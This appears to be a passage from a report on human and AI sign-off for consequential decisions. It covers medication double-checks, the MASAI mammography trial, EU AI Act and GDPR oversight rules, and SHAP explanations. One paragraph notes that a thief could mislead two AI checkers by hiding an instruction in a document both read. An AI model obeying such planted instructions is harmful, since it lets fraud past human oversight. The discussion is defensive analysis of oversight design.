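Strictly, dual sign-off means that either person can veto. If a freeze is blocked only when both object, false vetoes almost disappear, but more wrong freezes get through than with a single reviewer. Arbitration is barely better than one reviewer at catching errors, but it removes most of the false vetoes. It requires a third person to decide about 97 disputed cases a week. That person may do better than the table assumes, since they know the case is disputed and can spend longer on it.

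In Skåne, two radiologists reassess difficult mammograms at a consensus meeting and decide jointly. A bank could hardly hold a meeting while a thief is emptying an account, but it could block payments to new recipients until someone resolves the reviewers' disagreement. Letting the more senior reviewer decide is quick, but then the junior's signature offers no protection against the senior's mistakes.

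### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to the patient. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm compared with single checks. Of the three studies they rated as good, one linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no significant association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

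The good study without a significant result was a randomised trial in which 43 pairs of nurses looked after a simulated patient. The experimenters planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses caught the wrong dose in 33 per cent of cases when hospital policy required a double check and in 9 per cent when it didn't. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100 and 54 per cent. These estimates are very imprecise, and the two groups handled different drugs. The double-check group had insulin, which nurses may treat with more care anyway.

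An older trial on real wards found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the trial's researchers questioned whether the difference was large enough to matter clinically.

Only three of the 13 studies reported whether the second nurse checked independently. Westbrook and colleagues (2020) recorded this in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

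Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently checked 36 of these, or 1 per cent. For 92.5 per cent they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose. The remaining 6.5 per cent had an incomplete check or none.

Where policy required double checks, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high when one was done as when it was not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a useful reduction or with none. They include only 36 independent checks, which are too few to judge the effect of independent checking.

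Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from Westbrook's research centre, reports error rates of 29 per 100 of these doses with a double check and 37 without. Perhaps people check better when they have a reason to ask for help. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the nurses or the doses.

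Interviews and observation in other paediatric units suggest why primed checks are so common. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes them as "performative at best", a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. One nurse said she didn't repeat the whole process for a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This shortcut saves time on most days, but it won't catch a dose that was already wrong on Wednesday.

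Double checks also take time, an average of 6.4 minutes each in Westbrook's study, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, checking the bank's 1,000 weekly freezes would take nearly three full-time reviewers. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads, see little risk or have no second nurse available. Only four of the 14 studies they reviewed examined remedies, such as reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems, and the evaluations were limited and inconsistent.

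The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which works to prevent medication errors, agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* defended selective use of independent checks. That position fits the evidence. A hospital that requires a second signature for nearly everything should expect most second signers to sign without making their own judgement.

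### When software takes over the second reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested replacing most second readings by radiologists with AI support. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to read the images before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious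 false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines both papers, with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
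| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same false-positive rate. The main question was whether interval cancers would become more common, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20 per cent. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly rules out a 20 per cent increase. The result doesn't establish a decrease, so the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", slightly overstates it.

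Sensitivity here means the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening would probably have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and they found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is some reassurance against overdiagnosis.

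MASAI kept second readers but used the software to decide which examinations they should read. The number of readings per woman fell from 2.07 to 1.15, and the remaining second readings went mostly to the tenth of examinations with the highest risk. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies with the same version of the software had found that this tenth contained 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers.

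The trial can't show how much of the gain came from this sorting and how much from the scores, the marks or the recall instruction. It also compared AI support with Skåne's sequential double reading, so two radiologists reading blind might have been a harder standard to match. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit with one AI system, and they knew which group each examination belonged to. A larger British trial called EDITH should help address some of these limitations. It will test whether AI can allow one specialist instead of two to review most images, and nearly 700,000 women will take part at 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

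### What carries over to AI actions

The findings from hospital wards probably carry over well to sign-off on AI decisions. Clicking "approve" takes even less effort than signing a drug chart, and a second reviewer who handles familiar requests all day has the same reasons to skip the check as a nurse who has given the same dose before. Software can, however, hide the first decision from the second reviewer, whereas a nurse may already have heard a colleague read out the dose.

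Applying the mammography results to bank decisions requires more caution. A radiologist in MASAI looked at the images before seeing the software's marks, whereas a bank reviewer usually starts from a finished proposal to freeze an account. Most of the radiologists also read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and cancer registries eventually reveal many of the cancers they miss. A bank that never rechecks approved freezes has no similar way to find its mistakes, so it couldn't tell whether replacing a second reviewer with software had made its decisions better or worse.

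AI agents can also make it unclear who the maker is. Suppose an employee tells an agent to pay a supplier, the agent prepares the transfer, and the same employee approves it. The log lists a maker and a checker, but only one person was involved, and that person could be stealing. To protect against fraud, the bank has to treat the employee who gave the instruction as the maker and require somebody else to approve the transfer. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires two natural persons to verify certain biometric identifications, so an agent's approval would not count.

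### Can a second AI model be the second signatory?

In breast screening, software has done well as an independent reader. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower in which one radiologist plus AI performed as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study led by Ritse Mann of Radboud University Medical Center, in which a radiologist plus AI found more cancers than two radiologists. Dembrower's team also tried AI as a third reader, as described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's result, and an examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

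In those studies the software checked the same images as a person. A second model that checks an AI model's proposals has a harder task, because every wrong proposal comes from a case that misled the first model. If the second model learned from similar data, many of the same cases may mislead it too. A second model that approved every freeze would still be right 95 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of its value as a signatory. The bank should test it on freezes that the first model got wrong.

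The same applies when the second model backs up a human reviewer. If the two have different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the chance that both miss becomes

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*·√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)·*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If a person misses 40 per cent of wrong freezes, a model misses 20 per cent, and *r* is 0.5, about 9 of the 50 wrong freezes get past both. If the model were replaced by a second person who also misses 40 per cent, but independently of the first, 8 would get past both. So a checker with half the error rate can be slightly less useful than one whose mistakes are independent of the first person's.

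Upgrading the model doesn't necessarily help with the cases that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 per cent.

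Running the same model twice with different instructions is likely to produce highly correlated errors. A model from another developer may do better, particularly if it is given different evidence. An ordinary program that checks fixed rules, such as whether the customer has told the bank about a large purchase, may also do better. The second model should assess the case before it is given the first one's reasoning, for the same reason that a second radiologist might read a scan without knowing the first one's findings.

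Deliberate attacks are harder to deal with. A thief may be able to mislead both models by hiding an instruction in one document that they both read. If one administrator can change both models, two approvals give no more protection than one should that administrator prove disloyal. The Australian Signals Directorate is therefore sensible to want a person's approval when the stakes are high. When the stakes are moderate and other agents may approve, an organisation would still want to know how often its agents have approved the same mistake.

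## What the law requires of reviewers and explanations

European Union law regulates human review mainly through the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act requires the makers and users of certain AI systems to make effective review possible. The GDPR protects people from important decisions that no human really made. Both laws can apply to the same system, and neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

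### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

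The account-freezing model is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers software that evaluates people's creditworthiness but, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes, it makes an exception for fraud detection. A model that scores loan applicants would be high-risk. Suppose the same bank also uses one, and a loan officer confirms or overrides its recommendations.

A loan model stays in the high-risk category even if a loan officer signs off on its decisions, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning as being that a person's involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, so it can't change the classification. The draft also treats linked systems or agents as one system if their joint output shapes a decision about a person, so a bank can't avoid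 the classification by splitting its loan model into harmless-looking parts. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission had not adopted the final text as of 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. These dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

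Even then, the rules will not apply to many systems already in use. If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that launches its loan model in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design could run it for years without meeting the Act's oversight requirements.

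### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. Under the current text, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also deliver the system in a way that enables reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

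| What the reviewer must be able to do | Example for a loan officer |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | The manual warns that the model does badly on self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training covers the temptation to follow the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that 0.26 is an estimated chance of default |
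| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The officer can grant a loan that the model would refuse |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Halting the model sends applications to a manual queue instead of refusing them |

Under Article 14, how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The article doesn't specify an approval gate, a veto window or any particular kind of explanation. It mentions "interpretation tools" only as an example of what might help a reviewer understand an output.

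Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but the provision is weak. They object that it requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where managers set workloads and targets. Awareness may not help much anyway, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency even in experts, and there is little reason to expect instructions in a manual to prevent it.

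Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the provision to be hard to enforce. To prove that a loan officer relied too heavily on the model, an authority would need to know what an unbiased officer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Companies that follow these standards will be presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

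Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If an Annex III system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it uses the system.

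According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. The chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person can do the job. A loan officer who needs a manager's permission for every override arguably lacks authority, and one with two minutes for each file arguably lacks support. The argument about time is harder to win because Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources.

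### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a form of dual sign-off for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database). A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If a casino could lawfully use cameras to look for banned gamblers, two employees would have to check a match before the casino turned the visitor away.

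The Act doesn't expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer, though "separately" sounds like it requires independent judgement. Under the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. The log would look the same whether the second person compared the faces or just trusted a colleague. Only 1 per cent of the mandatory double checks in Westbrook's hospital study were independent, so a casino would be unwise to assume that two log entries show independent judgements.

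EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The exemption can remove the second check in settings where a wrong match may lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Police who use such a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect must still generally obtain authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, either from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. But whoever authorises the search decides only whether the police may look for the suspect, not whether the software found the right person.

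### When a signature counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

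Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human signature. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token signature doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. The bank's account freezes raise much the same issue, so the bank should keep evidence of what its reviewers looked at and when they disagreed with the model.

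A related problem arises when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Without this ruling, applicants could have been left with no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed them one and the lender would usually have been unable to give one.

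The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. How often people agree with the system would be a poor test on its own, for the same reason that an approval rate is a poor measure of whether they check its output.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would make it easier for companies to decide without a reviewer, but a decision that a person signed only as a formality still wouldn't count as a human decision.

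The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with effect from February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

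Failing the test matters less in Britain than in the EU. British law now generally permits solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. If its reviewers approved every freeze unread, a British bank would have to give its customers these safeguards. An EU bank would also have to show that one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, or the freezes would be unlawful.

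### Federal agencies in the United States

The main US federal rules come from M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a private bank. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. As in the Commission's draft guidelines, a system stays in the category even when a person oversees the decision.

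Memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the people who operate them. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people ask for a human review or appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to put these practices in place and requires them to stop using systems that don't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A December 2025 memorandum added rules on buying language models without withdrawing M-25-21.

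M-25-21 has less detail than Article 14 about what a reviewer must be able to do, but it puts testing, training and appeals in one list of duties for the agency that uses the system. It is also easier to change, because the executive branch can replace it without Congress, as it did with the previous administration's memorandum.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected a right to an explanation, whereas Article 14 concerns what the reviewer needs. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the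 decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, so on a plain reading, an applicant refused a loan on the basis of a model's output can't use Article 86 if the model was already in service, until the rules for Annex III systems start and the bank significantly changes the model.

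The GDPR already gives people a similar right. When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy.

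The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step would suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

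Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which is one reason the research programme AlgoSoc thinks its practical effect may be limited. But it does cover decisions in which a person played a real part. Once Article 86 starts to apply, a refused loan applicant should be able to use the GDPR if the loan officer rubber-stamped the refusal and Article 86 if the officer considered the case.

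Article 86 doesn't cover a customer whose account the bank has frozen, because fraud detection isn't high-risk. The GDPR guarantees a right to an explanation of the model's logic only for solely automated decisions, so the customer has a stronger claim to one if the reviewer never opened the file than if the reviewer examined it carefully. Payment law partly fills this gap by requiring a bank to give reasons when it blocks a card, unless doing so would compromise security.

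### Would a SHAP chart be enough?

Suppose a bank sends a refused loan applicant a SHAP chart and nothing else. SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline. The applicant has missed a payment and recently changed jobs. The model estimates the chance of default at 0.26, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.20.

| Applicant's situation | Model's score | Result |
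| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem (the baseline) | 0.10 | Loan |
| New job only | 0.22 | Refusal |
| Missed payment only | 0.24 | Refusal |
| Both | 0.26 | Refusal |

SHAP attributes 0.09 to the missed payment and 0.07 to the new job, which add to the baseline of 0.10 to give a score of 0.26. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 0.22 and the bank would still have refused the loan, but the applicant may reasonably conclude from the chart that it would have been 0.17, low enough for a loan. She would make the same mistake about the new job, expecting 0.19 when the true figure is 0.24. Either problem alone leads to a refusal, although the chart makes it look as though removing one would get her the loan.

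The arithmetic in the chart is correct, but the chart doesn't show how different data would have changed the result, which the Court suggested a company could explain. It also omits the threshold and the loan officer's part in the decision, and Article 86 expressly requires an account of the system's role. If the chart isn't faithful to the model, it doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied" either.

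A SHAP chart alone would probably not satisfy either right here, though the Court did not rule on SHAP and might accept a chart in a simpler case. A short letter could do better by stating that the bank refuses applicants who score above 0.20, that either problem alone was enough to put her above that threshold, and that a loan officer reviewed the file and found no reason to depart from the score. She could then check whether the missed payment was hers. The bank could use SHAP to help draft the letter, as long as somebody also ran the model with changed inputs.

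*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That seems the right test, because a bar marked "payment history" in a feature-attribution chart gives an applicant little to dispute if she can't tell which payment the model counted.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

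In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, the presence of a person makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer who approved the output.

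The bank's managers might reject a loan model that would wrongly refuse one applicant in ten on its own, but accept the same model because a loan officer checks every refusal. If the officer catches only a fifth of the mistakes, 8 per cent of applicants are still wrongly refused, and a named employee has now signed each of those refusals.

One reply is that the AI Act regulates the system's design as well as the reviewer's presence. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and accuracy, have been met. The Act also puts its legal duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who clicks "approve". A bank that gave its loan officer no way to override the model couldn't defend itself by pointing to the officer's approval.

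This reply answers Green's second objection better than his first. A well-designed override button doesn't help an officer who can't tell which refusals are wrong, and Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism of the automation-bias provision applies here too. The Act's duties also don't stop an employer from disciplining the officer.

Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve that case before the agency adopted the system. Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A regulator could move some way towards Green's proposal by treating such a measurement as part of showing that people can "effectively" oversee the system. The measurement could come, for instance, from the forced-error tests that Spain's AESIA recommends.

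## How SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs

The refused loan applicant's SHAP chart gave 0.09 to her missed payment and 0.07 to her new job. Those numbers come from a rule that the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing money among people who earned it together when none of them could have earned it all alone.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates the rule with gloves. One person owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. A pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. The three arrive in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. The owner of the left glove adds $1 unless they arrive first, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so their average payment is about 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove adds $1 only by arriving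 second, straight after the left glove. That happens in one order out of six, so their average payment is about 17 cents. These averages are the Shapley values. In a competitive market, a right glove would sell for nothing because there are more right gloves than left ones.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies this rule to models. The players become the model's inputs, or features, and the payoff becomes its output. If the model has *d* features, the share of feature *i* is

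*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over all such sets. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all *d*! orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

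### One freeze worked by hand

Take a stripped-down version of the bank's model that has only two inputs, and suppose the bank freezes any account that scores above 0.70.

| Recipient of the payment | Customer's device | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.10 |
| New | Familiar | 0.30 |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 0.20 |
| New | Unfamiliar | 0.80 |

Suppose a customer pays a new recipient from an unfamiliar device, and the bank freezes the account because its model gives a score of 0.80. The score is 0.10 before the model takes either input into account. SHAP adds the inputs in each possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. If the recipient is added first, it raises the score by 0.20, to 0.30, and the device then adds 0.50. If the device is added first, it adds 0.10 and the recipient then adds 0.60. The recipient's average contribution is 0.40 and the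 device's is 0.30. Together they account for the 0.70 difference between the starting score and the final score.

Using only one order would mislead, because the device looks more important in the first order and the recipient looks more important in the second. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found this fault in an older method that used a single order. The method could give a feature less credit after they changed the model so that the feature clearly mattered more.

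Most of this score comes from the combination of a new recipient and an unfamiliar device. The recipient alone adds 0.20 and the device alone adds 0.10, while the remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present. Shapley's rule splits that 0.40 equally between them. The usual bar chart doesn't show this interaction, but Lundberg and colleagues also define "SHAP interaction values", which would list 0.20 for the recipient, 0.10 for the device and 0.40 for the pair. A reviewer could then see that the model treats a new recipient as fairly ordinary unless the device is also unfamiliar.

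### What the axioms settle

Shapley's rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency means the shares add up to the whole amount, here 0.70. Symmetry means two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every combination of the others. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

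The list of axioms varies between sources. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* has three, because its version of efficiency already covers dummies. Lundberg and Lee use a different set that includes "consistency", which the older method lacked. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination, that feature's share must not fall.

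No other rule satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a proof and describes families of rules that satisfy only some of the axioms. Someone who thinks the device deserves more than half of the shared 0.40 therefore has to reject an axiom, but has not made an arithmetic mistake.

The theorem also takes *v* as given, so it doesn't help a bank choose *v*. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), for example, proves uniqueness for one fixed way of simulating absent features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" because researchers define *v* in many ways and get very different results. That is a little strong, because once the bank has chosen *v*, the theorem does rule out every other way of dividing the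 score.

### What it means for an input to be absent

The worked example defined "absent" as "familiar", but other definitions are possible. Most models need a value for every feature, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes, so software can't leave one blank. Developers could train a new model without the feature, but they would need one for every combination of features, and the bank doesn't use any of those models to freeze accounts. Instead, they usually keep the original model and fill the gap with substitute values.

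The fixed-baseline version takes the substitutes from one reference account, so it explains why an account scored higher than that reference. The explanation depends heavily on which reference is used. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, observe in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point. For example, zero is not a neutral value for an account's age, because an account that is zero days old is suspicious in itself.

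The marginal version draws the substitutes from the bank's other accounts, regardless of the present features' values, and averages the model's outputs. This measures how the output responds when someone sets an input and lets the rest vary as usual. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the marginal version is equivalent to averaging fixed-baseline results over many reference accounts.

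The conditional version draws only from accounts that match on the features that are present. It shows how much the expected output changes once a feature's value is known.

Suppose that out of 100 typical payments, 70 have neither warning sign, 10 have only a new recipient, 10 have only an unfamiliar device, and 10 have both. The average score is then 0.20. The marginal version of *v* for the new recipient alone uses the devices in all 100 payments. Twenty of those devices are unfamiliar, so *v* is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40. The conditional version uses only the 20 payments to new recipients. Half of those also have an unfamiliar device, so *v* is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55.

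| Version | Starting value | New recipient | Unfamiliar device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline (both familiar) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Marginal | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Conditional | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.275 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same freeze, and each adds up to 0.80.

The differences can be much larger. An example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) can be adapted to a bank. A model outputs 1 if a payment goes overseas and 0 if it doesn't, and doesn't use the currency. Half of all payments go overseas, and exactly those are in a foreign currency. For an overseas payment, the marginal version gives 0.50 to the destination and 0 to the currency. The conditional version gives 0.25 to each, because anyone who knows the currency can infer the destination. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect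 in a simple model of diabetes progression, where the conditional version gave credit to the seven of ten features that the model didn't use.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right one, since changing the currency field would never change the output. But the marginal version has a drawback, described in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). It feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as an overseas payment in the home currency, which the model was not trained on. The conditional version avoids these combinations but requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

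That estimate is hard to make. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the simplest method gives every feature the same share if no other account exactly matches the one under review on any feature. Researchers therefore match accounts that are similar, or train another model to fill in the missing data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries the second approach with large models pretrained on many tables of data.

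Giving credit to an ignored feature can also be useful. Suppose the bank's model ignores nationality but relies on payment destinations that closely correlate with it. The marginal version gives nationality zero credit, while the conditional version can show an auditor that nationality still predicts the score. A reviewer with a few minutes for each file is probably better off with the marginal version, because it won't send them to check a field the model ignored.

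A chart labelled "SHAP" may use either conditional or marginal averages. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their practical methods could assume that features are independent, which makes the averages marginal. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues approximated the conditional version by default and offered the independence assumption as an option, whereas *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes the same software as marginal. A bank should find out which version its charts use and tell its reviewers.

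### Computing the shares when there are too many combinations

The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to 2ᵈ for *d* features. The fraud data that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used had 54 features, or about 18 quadrillion combinations. At a million combinations a second, one explanation would take about 570 years.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP tries only a sample of the combinations and fits a regression to the results. It looks for one number per feature, such that the starting value plus the numbers of the features present comes as close as possible to *v*(*S*). More exactly, it minimises

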